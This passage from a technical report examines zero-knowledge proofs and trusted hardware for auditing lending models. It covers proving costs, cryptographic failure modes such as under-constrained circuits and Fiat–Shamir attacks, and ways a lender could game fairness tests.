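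| System | Computation tested | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model | Openings (35.9%) with 1,024 tokens, building the witness (44.0%) with 2,048 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters | A mixture of lookups and sumcheck that its timers cannot separate (45–63% on a GPU) |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters | For the smaller model, openings (46.7%) with 64 tokens, falling to 26.1% with 2,048 |
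| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck (80–85%) |
| ZKTorch | A small part of a neural network | Committing (56.3%) |
| VeriDP | One step of privacy-protecting training on small networks | Almost none on committing or building the witness |

No single step dominates everywhere, which limits the benefit of faster hardware for any one of them. If a step takes a share *f* of the time and a new chip makes it *k* times faster, the whole proof becomes faster by a factor of

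1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

With 2,048 tokens, openings took 25.5% of zkLLM's proving time, so even instant openings would make the proof only 1.34 times faster. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU program that made sumcheck almost eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster.

Better software does not always make proving faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have saved time, such as keeping data on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. The total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of the changes slowed zkLLM down on the machine used and cancelled out the gains.

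The time needed to open the commitments to the model's weights barely depends on the length of the applicant's file, because the weights are the same for every file. With VeriLoRA, this step took about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the time varied by less than 1% between 64 and 2,048 tokens. The time needed to open the commitments to intermediate values, which do depend on the text, rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range.

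The weights therefore accounted for 65% of the opening time for the shortest text but only 17% for the longest. A lender with many short files could save the most by merging the openings for several files into one. This evidence comes from fine-tuning, however, and the only related finding Xia and colleagues have for ordinary use of a model is that openings took up a smaller share of zkLLM's time when the text was longer.

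### A single layer or the whole model

Xia and colleagues list proving times for zkLLM of 33.6 seconds with 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds with 2,048. At first sight, these look like a huge improvement on the published 803 seconds. But they cover only one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. A whole pass over 2,048 tokens would take about

32 × 47.8 = 1,530 seconds,

or 25.5 minutes. That is 1.9 times the published figure, for a model only about half as large.

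Several differences could explain the gap. Xia and colleagues used a reorganised version of the code, artificial weights and a different type of A100 card. They also extrapolated from one layer and ran the 2,048-token test only twice. They present the result as context rather than as a failed attempt to reproduce the original.

The version they tested may also not meet the lender's needs, because it did not tie the proved result to the values of the weights. A run with altered weights still passed the check. Adding this link and the Fiat–Shamir transform, which was also missing, would probably increase the time, so a lender planning to use zkLLM should measure a complete proof before relying on either figure.

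### When the proof does not fit in memory

A lender can wait longer for a slow proof, but a proof that needs more memory than the machine has will not finish. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the amount of memory was a much harder limit than moving data, which took at most 8% of the time where they could measure it.

VeriLoRA's fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes of GPU memory by the software's own count and 56 gigabytes by an outside measurement. This was too much for a 40-gigabyte A100, but the step finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same step needed 39.9 gigabytes and would barely have fitted on the smaller card.

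DeepProve ran out of memory on the 40-gigabyte card even with Gemma 3, which has only 270 million parameters. The cause was the size of the model's vocabulary, not the length of the text. DeepProve ran on the larger card, but it also used between 60 gigabytes of the server's ordinary memory with 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes with 1,024. Xia and colleagues could not get it to run a 7-billion-parameter model on any machine they tried, partly because of memory and partly because of a software fault. Its published speeds are therefore little evidence of how it would handle a larger model.

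zkLLM used less memory in their tests, because it works through a model one layer at a time. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter model needed 29.3 gigabytes on the GPU with 2,048 tokens, and less than one gigabyte in the rest of the server.

A new model also needs preparation before the lender can prove anything. DeepProve took 295 to 460 seconds to do this, longer than the 270 seconds it took to prove a text of 64 tokens. A lender that uses one approved model for a year prepares it only once, so this adds almost no time per decision.

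### Attestable's claim

On 11 August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for large language models. Its figures are far better than any in the table above. Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* reports that the founders and early staff include several people from Starkware, an Israeli blockchain company. Attestable had raised nearly $20 million by February, before it had a product.

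Attestable's technical post, as noze describes it, gives results for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100 GPU. The company reports 53 tokens per second for a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are about 4.6 to 8.3 megabytes, and a CPU checks one in 0.16 to 0.65 seconds. If the rate applies to every token, the proof for the 16,000-token text takes about five minutes. The post does not give the total proving time or the memory required.

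Attestable says it proves all nonlinear operations, such as softmax, in floating-point arithmetic. It converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so the proof covers a quantised version of the model. The limit of 16,000 tokens is a sixteenth of Gemma 4's normal context length. The company calls both limits temporary and its measurements "alpha results", though elsewhere in the same post it describes quantisation as its only current limitation.

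The company calls these proofs zero-knowledge, but it does not name its proof system, so outsiders cannot check whether a proof hides the weights. The test does not show this either, because it used Gemma, whose weights Google publishes. There is also no published analysis of the company's claims about security against quantum computers.

The speed could be possible. A model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 billion additions and multiplications per token, or 3.3 trillion per second at 53 tokens per second. NVIDIA rates the H100 at nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the GPU could in principle do about 600 times the model's work. Whether a sound proof fits within that capacity depends on the proof system, which Attestable has not disclosed.

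On 12 August, noze found nothing public that would let an outsider repeat the tests. In November, Xia and colleagues still had only the company's own figures, which they labelled as coming from a vendor's blog post without peer review. There is no known independent reproduction. A lender interested in the product should ask for a soundness analysis and a trial on its own model, in which the lender's engineers change some weights and confirm that the check fails.

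### The price of one decision

A single zkLLM proof, at an assumed rent of $2 per hour for the A100, costs

803 / 3,600 × $2 = $0.45.

The table compares this with the small credit network and with the slower result that Xia and colleagues' measurements imply. The credit network's cost is calculated at an assumed computer price of $0.50 per hour.

| Computation | Proving time | One proof | 1,000 proofs |
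|---|---|---|---|
| Credit network, one score | 0.74 seconds | $0.0001 | $0.10 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, one pass over 2,048 tokens, published time | 803 seconds | $0.45 | $446 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, one pass over 2,048 tokens, extrapolated from one layer | 1,530 seconds | $0.85 | $850 |

For the credit network, the computing cost is negligible, and the lender would probably spend far more on engineers to build and maintain the system. Even 45 cents is small compared with the amount at stake in most loans. The applicant does not have to wait 13 minutes for an answer, because the lender can finish the proof afterwards. To handle a thousand files a day, the lender would need ten A100s running almost continuously.

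These prices cover a single forward pass, which is enough if the language model gives only a score or a one-word answer. If it reads a file of 1,024 tokens and writes an assessment of 256, proving each new token separately would take about 32 hours and cost $64 at zkLLM's published speed of 0.39 seconds per token. Proving the finished text in one pass, as DeepProve and zkAgent do, would take about eight minutes at the same speed and cost 28 cents. Nobody has published such a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, and both estimates assume that proving time rises in proportion to the length of the text.

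A chat service has much less money to spend on each answer. Proving a million answers a day at 803 seconds each would take about 9,300 A100s running continuously and cost $446,000 a day. In the earlier example of a thousand loan assessments, writing each one cost less than a fifth of a cent, even with a much larger model, and confidential computing added about 0.03 cents. A 45-cent proof would cost more than 250 times as much as writing the assessment.

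Chat users also expect an answer within seconds. The service could send the proof later, but this would not reduce the bill, and the service would have to store the proofs or deliver them to users. At 18 megabytes each, the largest size measured for DeepProve, a million proofs would take up 18 terabytes per day. The lender's thousand would take up 18 gigabytes.

### How quickly proofs are getting faster

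Progress is easiest to measure on GPT-2, because developers have used this small model for years. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT proves it nearly 185 times faster than ZKML, a 2024 system, which cuts the time from more than an hour to about 22 seconds. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's notice of a talk on newer work, gives 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 three years earlier. It is unclear from the notice whether both figures come from the same hardware, so some of this 2,400-fold improvement may be due to faster machines.

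Wang and colleagues compared zkAgent with zkGPT on a GPT-2 session of 512 tokens and found zkAgent 767 times faster. Much of this gain comes from proving the text once rather than once for each token. If zkGPT had to make 512 proofs, over texts that grew from 1 to 512 tokens, it would process about 256 times as many tokens as a single pass, which leaves only about a threefold gain from other sources. A lender whose model produces a score in one pass would get only that threefold gain.

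In the same comparison, verifying the whole session took 0.42 seconds with zkAgent and 4,361 seconds, or more than an hour, with zkGPT. Xia and colleagues report that a later version of zkAgent reduced proving time on the same task from 0.40 to about 0.30 seconds per token. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also claim that their proofs are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems.

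A proof's slowdown is how many times longer it takes than running the model. Developers often use this ratio to describe progress, but it can mislead. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) tested six proof systems on small neural networks and reported a slowdown of about 1,000 times. As noze points out, the two times the paper gives just before that figure, 0.008 and 0.6 seconds, differ by a factor of only 75. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for a layer in zkLLM, but 5,000 to 11,000 times for fine-tuning with VeriLoRA. The time and cost of a complete proof are more useful to a lender.

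The size of the models that zero-knowledge systems can handle has grown less than the systems' speed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who study how to verify the training of the largest AI models, put the limit of earlier systems at about 13 billion parameters. zkLLM reached that size in 2024, but most newer systems in the table have published results only for models with under 300 million parameters. If others can confirm Attestable's result, its model would be more than twice as large as zkLLM's.

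## How a proof that verifies can still mislead

When the examiner checks the proof for the refused loan, the software reports that it is valid or invalid. A valid proof can still mislead her if it concerns the wrong model or invented data, if the lender decided with a different version of the model, or if an error in the circuit or the proof system lets false values pass. She can detect the wrong model by comparing two numbers, but finding an error in the proof system usually takes a specialist.

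### The wrong model or invented data

The proof identifies the model only by a commitment to its weights, and the checking software has no list of approved models. If the lender supplies both the proof and the commitment, it can use a harsher model and the check will still succeed. The examiner should therefore take the commitment from the supervisor's own files. She also needs a trustworthy verification key, a short file that determines which circuit the software checks. If the key is for a different circuit, a proof about the wrong calculation would pass.

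A genuine proof may also belong to a different loan application. *VRMaaS*, a system for proving the scores that one AI model gives to another's answers during training, prevents this by including a request identifier in the public statement, along with the model's commitment and configuration. If the loan proof likewise includes the application number, the lender cannot use the proof of one applicant's refusal for another applicant.

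Invented data are harder to spot, because a commitment to a false income looks the same as a commitment to a true one. The examiner can compare the committed figures with the applicant's copies, or the lender can prove where the figures came from. If the credit bureau signs its reports, the circuit can check the signature, read the debts from the signed text and pass them to the model. It must also check the name and date, or the lender could use a genuine report about someone else or an old one about the applicant. For a small credit model, checking the signature may take more arithmetic than computing the score.

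Many data sources do not sign what they send, but they do use TLS. zkTLS adds an outside party, often called a notary, so that the lender cannot use the connection's shared keys to forge the bureau's reply. In one common design:

1. The lender and the notary act together as the client. Each has only a share of the keys, so the lender cannot create a message that appears to come from the bureau.
2. The bureau replies as it would to any client, and the lender commits to the encrypted reply.
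3. The notary then releases its share, which lets the lender read and check the reply.
4. The notary signs the commitment, the server's name and the time.
5. The lender proves that the committed reply contains the figures that went into the model.

The notary never sees the report's contents. In a design that needs less computation, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, but this is safe only if the lender cannot tamper with the connection between the notary and the bureau. In either design, a notary that colludes with the lender can vouch for a report the bureau never sent. zkTLS also does not correct mistakes in the bureau's records.

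Wang and colleagues' zkAgent, which can include zkTLS proofs, took 99.74 seconds to prove a complete run of a coding assistant and 0.28 seconds to check the proof. Proofs that cover outside tools can therefore be practical, though this test used a coding assistant rather than a request to a credit bureau.

### When rounding changes the decision

The lender may generate proofs for the quantised model but make decisions with the original. The table shows how the two could disagree about an applicant, using an invented formula and weights rounded to two decimal places.

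| | Applicant's figure | Original weight | Points | Rounded weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting points | – | – | 480.5 | – | 480.5 |
| Income in thousands | 64 | 1.874 | 119.936 | 1.87 | 119.68 |
| Months of payments on time | 48 | 0.963 | 46.224 | 0.96 | 46.08 |
| Debts in thousands | 22 | −1.206 | −26.532 | −1.21 | −26.62 |
| Score | | | 620.128 | | 619.64 |

With a cut-off of 620, the original model approves the loan and the quantised one refuses it. The applicant whose refusal the examiner is reviewing scored 587, so half a point would not have helped him. Rounding the final scores to whole points would give 620 in both columns of the table, but applicants scoring near 619.5 would then have the same problem.

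The number of changed decisions is roughly

applicants per point near the cut-off × average size of the score error.

If each one-point band near the cut-off contains 500 applicants a year and the average error is a quarter of a point, about 125 decisions a year change.

Published measurements provide little evidence about this risk. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves GPT-2 and Gemma 3 without "any significant loss in accuracy", and Yang and colleagues claim better numerical precision for OpenLLM. NanoZK changed perplexity only slightly. These results are for language models, and an average can stay the same while individual decisions change in both directions.

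The examiner can detect the problem if the score in the lender's log differs from the one in the proof. The lender can remove the problem by using the quantised model for the decision itself, or make it rarer by using a finer scale. With three decimal places, the weights in the table would be exact, but the proof would have to handle larger numbers.

### When the circuit omits a constraint

Proof software computes the witness values and then proves that they satisfy the circuit's equations, called constraints. If the developer forgets a constraint, normal tests still pass because the unmodified software computes the right values. But a dishonest lender can change the software to insert a false value that the missing constraint would have ruled out.

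Suppose the circuit represents the loan decision by a number *b*, which should be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. To compare the score *s* with the cut-off, it computes

*z* = (2*b* − 1)(*s* − 620)

and checks that *z* appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 999. For a score of 640, *b* = 1 gives 20, which is in the table, and *b* = 0 gives −20, which is not. But *b* = 2 gives 60, which also passes. If the rest of the system treats anything other than 1 as a refusal, the lender can refuse this applicant and produce a valid proof. The examiner would notice a 2 in the public output, but in a larger circuit *b* may be a private intermediate value.

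The missing constraint is *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Even with this constraint, the lender can prove either decision when the score is exactly 620, because *z* is then 0 for both values of *b*. Replacing *s* − 620 with 2(*s* − 620) + 1 fixes this, because the result is never zero, but the table then has to be twice as long.

Mistakes like these are the most common kind in the largest published count. In *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check without contacting the prover. Of these, 124 let false statements pass, 14 caused true statements to fail and three leaked private information. Circuits contained 99 of the vulnerabilities, and 95 of those came from having too few constraints. The table lists the causes of the circuit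 errors, with invented examples for a credit model.

| Cause | Number | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation of the program into constraints | 34 | Rounding works for positive numbers but not for negative ones |
| No limits on inputs | 25 | The lender enters a huge field element as the debts, and it acts as a negative number |
| A computed value without a constraint | 14 | The comparison result *b* can be 2 |
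| Unsafe reuse of an existing circuit | 9 | A check for 16-bit numbers receives 32-bit ones |
| Errors in field arithmetic | 8 | A sum exceeds the field's size and starts again from zero |
| Other | 9 | The circuit keeps a value private that should be public |

The count comes mainly from blockchain projects, and many of the bugs have no demonstrated attack, so the percentages may not apply to machine learning. But neural networks need a lot of rounding and comparison, which are easy to translate wrongly.

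*Default Settings*, an anonymous Rekt News article on failures of zero-knowledge systems, describes one such error. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, found one wrong operator in a circuit. The circuit assigned a value without constraining it, so anyone could have forged a deposit record and emptied the service. The developers used the flaw themselves before anyone else could.

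### When the hash leaves something out

A sound circuit does not help if the proof software omits a value from the hash in the Fiat–Shamir transform. In the earlier matrix example, the true output was *y* = (17, 39), the challenge was *r* = (2, 7), and the check required *r*·*y* to equal 4 modulo 101. If the software leaves *y* out of the hash, changing *y* does not change *r*. The lender can then choose a false first entry, 18, and solve

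2·18 + 7*y*₂ = 4

to get *y*₂ = 82. The false output (18, 82) passes.

In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found this kind of error in six proof systems. One was Expander, which Xia and colleagues included in their speed measurements. Expander's software did not hash the public inputs, so an attacker could choose a false output and then solve for inputs that made the check succeed. Four of the others, Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M and Ceno, are zkVMs, the kind of software that a lender might use to prove a calculator's result. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026.

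According to Sheoran and Wik, academic papers contribute to these errors because they usually describe a protocol with a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Pressure to produce proofs faster also contributes. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that correct hashing forces the prover to finish one layer's proof before starting the next. If a supplier says it has removed this delay, the examiner's staff should ask how each challenge still depends on all the earlier messages.

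### An attack on Fiat–Shamir itself

A verifier can still accept a false statement even when the software hashes every message. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this can happen with some proofs based on GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol behind several zkML systems, whichever hash function the software uses. Their attack uses a circuit that itself computes the challenge.

The same small numbers illustrate the idea. The lender claims that the circuit's output is (17, 39), and the software hashes this claim and the commitment to the inputs to get *r* = (2, 7). A dishonest supplier has designed the circuit to compute the same hash while it runs and add (7, −2) to the correct result. The circuit's actual output is then (24, 37), so the claim is false. But

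2·24 + 7·37 = 307 = 4 (mod 101),

which is exactly what the check expects for (17, 39).

Normally, the lender cannot arrange such a match, because changing the claim or the inputs changes *r*. In the attack, only the circuit's internal results change, and basic GKR does not commit to those results before it derives *r*. A live examiner who picked *r* at random would defeat the attack, because the circuit could not compute *r* in advance.

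Experts disagree about the practical danger. Arnon and Yogev call the result "particularly alarming" because it threatens systems already in use (*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, 2025). Schneier finds it exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to attacks on real systems, because the circuits are still highly contrived (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*).

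*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, when a program generates the statement to be proved. The attacker still has to control that program, so the risk is small for a credit model whose circuit an independent reviewer has read, and greater for a service that accepts any program from its customers. A model supplier could in principle hide code for this attack in a circuit that nobody outside the company inspects.

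Banning hash functions from circuits would stop the attack in theory. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, since hash functions are simple and proof systems must handle large circuits. The loan proof may need a hash function for a legitimate purpose, such as checking the bureau's signature. Arnon and Yogev instead propose making the challenge harder to compute. The prover hashes its messages to get a puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution when it derives the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the circuit can perform, so the circuit cannot predict the challenge, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. Their security proof assumes an idealised hash function and covers only protocols with three messages, while GKR needs many rounds.

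Fenzi's simpler fix for generated statements is to have the software derive the first challenge from the finished statement rather than from the program that produced it. Fenzi proves that the result is as secure as the original proof system, which still has to be secure itself.

Formal verification may not cover this problem. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves the security of one GKR system, with part of the proof checked by computer, but its analysis excludes the Fiat–Shamir transform.

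### Failures in the trusted setup

Someone who has the secret from a trusted setup can forge proofs that the examiner cannot tell apart from genuine ones. The supervisor can protect itself by contributing to the setup and destroying its own share of the secret.

A setup can also fail without anyone leaking a secret. According to Rekt News, attackers emptied pools at two cryptocurrency services, Veil Cash and FoomCash, in early 2026 because the services' developers had skipped a step in the Groth16 setup. Two values in the verification key should have been independent, but both still had the software's default value, so the verifier accepted forged proofs. Veil Cash lost 2.9 ether, which the attacker returned, and FoomCash lost $2.26 million. Auditors had reviewed Veil Cash, but their review did not cover the faulty verifier.

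Unlike a leaked secret, this mistake is easy to find, because the two values in the key are identical. A lender that uses Groth16 should check for it after every new setup.

### What the score reveals about the weights

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but the public score can reveal them. In the table of rounded weights, raising the income from 64 to 65 thousand changes the score from 619.64 to 621.51, so the weight for income is 1.87. For a simple formula with 24 inputs, 25 well-chosen applications are enough to calculate all the weights and the starting points. A neural network is harder to copy, but someone can train an imitation on many of its scores. The proofs help the copier by guaranteeing that every score comes from the same model.

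A series of nearly identical applications may be a sign of copying. The lender can limit repeated applications, publish only the decision, and share the exact score only with the examiner. These steps slow copying but do not prevent it, because someone can still vary an application until the decision changes.

The supplier should also confirm that the software hides the witness. Chaliasos and colleagues note that some systems with "zk" in their name leave out the zero-knowledge property and use these proofs only because they are short.

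### What the examiner should demand

The examiner should ask for the circuit's source code and the exact version of the software that compiles it. Her staff or an independent reviewer can then generate the verification key themselves and compare it with the lender's. If the system uses a trusted setup, they also need the setup's public records.

She should also ask for an independent audit that covers the system as the lender runs it, including the setup, the verification key and the code that creates the challenges. Chaliasos and colleagues examined 75 audits with relevant findings, and only five used tools designed for SNARKs. Many of these tools work with only one circuit language, so reviewers should also test by hand, replacing a weight, an intermediate result, the score and the application number in turn with a false value and confirming that the check fails each time.

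The supplier should state the security level in bits. At a level of *k* bits, a forger needs about 2ᵏ attempts. If one GPU can make 10 billion attempts per second, a thousand GPUs would need about 32 hours at 60 bits, but a billion billion years at 128 bits. The figure should cover the whole system, and the supplier should state the assumptions behind it. *VRMaaS*, for example, shows that hashing adds a risk of at most *Q*/2^κ, where *Q* is the number of hashes the forger tries and κ is the hash length in bits. This limit assumes an ideal hash function, so it does not rule out the 2025 attack.

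Finally, the lender should run the original and quantised models on the same past applications and report every decision that changes. The test should include many applications that scored close to the cut-off, where changes are most likely. If a random sample of 3,000 such applications produces no changes, the examiner can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand similar decisions would change.

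## Proving accuracy or fairness over a whole test set

A model can compute every refusal correctly and still treat one group of applicants unfairly. To check for this, the examiner needs a statistic calculated over many applicants, and evidence that it describes the same model that refused this applicant. Either zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments can provide both, but a lender that chooses which applicants to include can obtain a valid proof of a misleading statistic.

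### From approvals to a ratio

Suppose the lender runs its model on 1,000 past applications from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 420 | 220 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 55% |

The difference of 15 percentage points is the demographic-parity gap. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55/0.70, or 0.786. If the supervisor requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the circuit can avoid division by checking

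5 · (approved in B) · (applicants in A) ≥ 4 · (approved in A) · (applicants in B).

The left side is 660,000 and the right side is 672,000, so the lender cannot prove the claim. But if the lender leaves eight refused group B applicants out of the test set, the right side falls to 658,560 and the proof succeeds.

A low ratio does not by itself establish discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts. With only 1,000 applicants, chance can also affect the ratio. If they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 0.87, so this test cannot show whether the model meets the requirement.

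### Committing, testing and checking later decisions

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe a procedure that works for many kinds of model. For the lender, it has four steps:

1. The lender turns the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on every test case and proves each output. Every proof contains the same hash.
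3. It combines the proofs into a claim about the whole test set, such as an accuracy or an approval ratio.
4. When the examiner later questions a decision, the lender proves that the model with that hash produced it.

For the third step, the lender can hand over all the proofs. The examiner can then calculate other statistics from the same outputs, such as error rates for each group, but the outputs make the model easier to copy. Or the lender can make another proof that reveals only the final statistic. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the statistic. The procedure assumes the test data is public, but a lender's test set contains personal files, so the lender should publish only a commitment to them.

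The fourth step covers only the decisions that the examiner questions. If the lender secretly used another model for 5% of its decisions, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing this. The commitment should also include the cut-off, because raising the cut-off changes the approval rates without changing any weights.

Proving time grows with the number of test cases. South and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to prove one output of a very small random forest (a model made of many decision trees), so 1,000 cases would take about 48 minutes. They report 2,781 seconds for one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, so 1,000 outputs would take 32 days on one machine.

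### Fair-lending statistics on real mortgage data

Proving every output separately is wasteful if the examiner wants only totals. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, cover 1,024 applicants with each proof and publish only the counts needed for the statistic. They used US mortgage applications from 2022, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Their model was a logistic regression with four inputs: income, loan amount, and the ratios of debt to income and of loan to property value. They proved two statistics for 32,768 applications:

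| | Gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Proved value | 0.0624 | 0.3336 |
| Value for all 102,477 test applications | 0.0653 | 0.3359 |
| Time for 32 proofs | About 2 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Total size of the proofs | 25 MB | 25 MB |
| Time to check them | Under 2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The small differences between the first two rows come mainly from sampling. The proved calibration value was within 0.0004 of the value from an ordinary calculation on the same 32,768 applications.

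Splitting the applicants into batches solved a numerical problem. When the researchers added all the results in one operation, the sum became too large for the circuit's lookup table, and the error reached 98% with 8,192 applicants. Adding the results in pairs was exact, but the software did not finish preparing the circuit in the time they allowed.

Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from what actually happens. A value of 0.33 is very poor, because it means the predictions are off by about 33 percentage points on average. The formula may partly explain the high value. It compares the number of correct predictions with the sum of the predicted probabilities, which makes sense only if each probability refers to the predicted outcome. Suppose each probability is instead the chance of approval. A model that gives some applicants a 10% chance, predicts refusal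 for all of them and is right nine times out of ten would be perfectly calibrated, but the formula would give an error of 0.8. The proof would be valid whichever probability was used, so the examiner has to check the definition.

Data cleaning had a large effect on the measured fairness. One application had a loan-to-value ratio about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably a placeholder code, and the proof for its batch did not finish. The researchers then capped each input at its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, which reduced the gap in approval rates for all test applications from 0.0911 to 0.0653. Uddin and colleagues attribute the change to that one application, although the caps altered other extreme values too. A lender that can choose its cleaning rules after seeing the results could therefore improve its fairness figure considerably.

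The title refers to SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 had already replaced when the paper appeared in August 2026. The paper lists nine requirements and suggests how to prove or document each one, but it implements only the two statistics and the data-cleaning rule. The other six remain proposals: comparison with a benchmark model, stress testing, monitoring for drift, independent validation, documentation, and the power to challenge a model. Cryptography can do little to prove some of them. For example, a digital signature can show that a validator signed a review, but not that the review was thorough.

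The implementation does not yet tie the statistic to later decisions, because it builds the weights into the circuit without a separate commitment to them. When the researchers retrained the model, a proof from one version failed against the other version's verification key, as it should. But a proof about a single refusal would use a different circuit with its own key, and the examiner could not tell from the two keys whether the weights were the same. Uddin and colleagues propose adding a separate commitment to the weights.

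They also found that ezkl rejected a boosted decision tree model, a common type in lending, and concluded that such models need a custom circuit. That may be too pessimistic, because South and colleagues used ezkl for their random forest and point to tools that convert trees into the matrix operations ezkl accepts.

### Fairness proofs without a test set

With *FairZK* (2025), the lender can prove a limit on the model's unfairness without running the model on individual applicants. The limit is calculated from the model's weights and some aggregate information about the inputs. This method is much faster for large models. The proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds.

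Because this approach does not use individual test cases, the lender cannot leave out inconvenient ones. But the aggregate information still has to come from a trustworthy source. The calculated upper limit on unfairness may also be much higher than the model's actual unfairness, so a fair model could fail. Uddin and colleagues note that the approach does not extend to statistics such as calibration, which require the model's outputs and the real outcomes.

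*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies a different property, individual fairness, for fully connected neural networks. This is roughly the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. It is closer to what the refused applicant wants to know, but a model can treat similar people alike and still approve far fewer applicants from one group.

### Running the test in protected hardware

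In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor sends encrypted test code and data to a TEE, and the model's owner sends the encrypted model. Neither party sees the other's material. The protected program runs the test and releases only the final score and an attestation containing hashes of the model, the code and the data. This attestation goes into a public log. When the model is later put into use, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each answer then comes with an attestation linking it to the question, the model and the model's audit score.

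The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights compressed to 4 bits, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (responses to toxic requests).

| | Nitro Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | L40S GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
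| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which more than doubled the cost. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for a CPU without an enclave. The prices in the table give a ratio of about 48 for the enclave. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, so a confidential GPU should avoid much of it.

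The protocol also lets the owner attest that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one, so that the compressed model's score can be used in place of the original's. The examiner should be cautious about this substitution, since their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, partly because of the compression, and a much smaller difference could move an approval ratio across the supervisor's threshold.

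### How a biased model can pass an honest test

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lender that knows the test cases in advance can train a model that behaves well on those cases and badly on everyone else. The lender can do this without leaving out any test cases.

Suppose the lender wants to refuse most people but must pass an accuracy test. It puts every test applicant in the training data with the correct decision. For each one, it adds invented applicants with slightly different figures, all marked as refusals. With 500 test applicants and 24 inputs, changing each input once up and once down gives 24,000 invented applicants. A decision tree trained to fit these data perfectly gets every test case right, but it approves only people whose figures almost exactly match those of an approved test applicant.

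The lender has run the training and the test honestly, so proofs of both are valid. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the test data and under 30% on new data from the same source. A similar method produced models that looked almost perfectly fair in the test but decided almost entirely by sex in use. The attacks also worked when the lender knew only part of the test data. Common statistical tests for differences between the training and test data did not reveal the attacks, because the attacker can add copies of the test cases to the training data until the two sets look alike.

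Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The error is to treat a correct proof about the test set as a proof about future applicants. They do not claim that the cryptography is broken.

The risk depends on the type of model. Most experiments used decision trees, with preliminary tests on boosted trees and neural networks. A logistic regression with four inputs, like the one in *ZK-SR117*, cannot memorise thousands of applicants, but its owner can still mislead the examiner by selecting favourable applicants.

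### Who should choose the test cases

Letting the examiner choose the data does not help if she picks a public dataset or sends the file to the lender too early. The lender has to commit to its model first. In a protocol that Luck and colleagues propose, the examiner draws *n* random test cases only after she has the commitment, and the lender then proves its result on them. If the permitted error rate is *t*, she accepts a measured rate of up to *t* + δ. A model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most

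2 · exp(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.1%. If the permitted error rate is 5%, she accepts a measured rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving δ would require four times as many cases.

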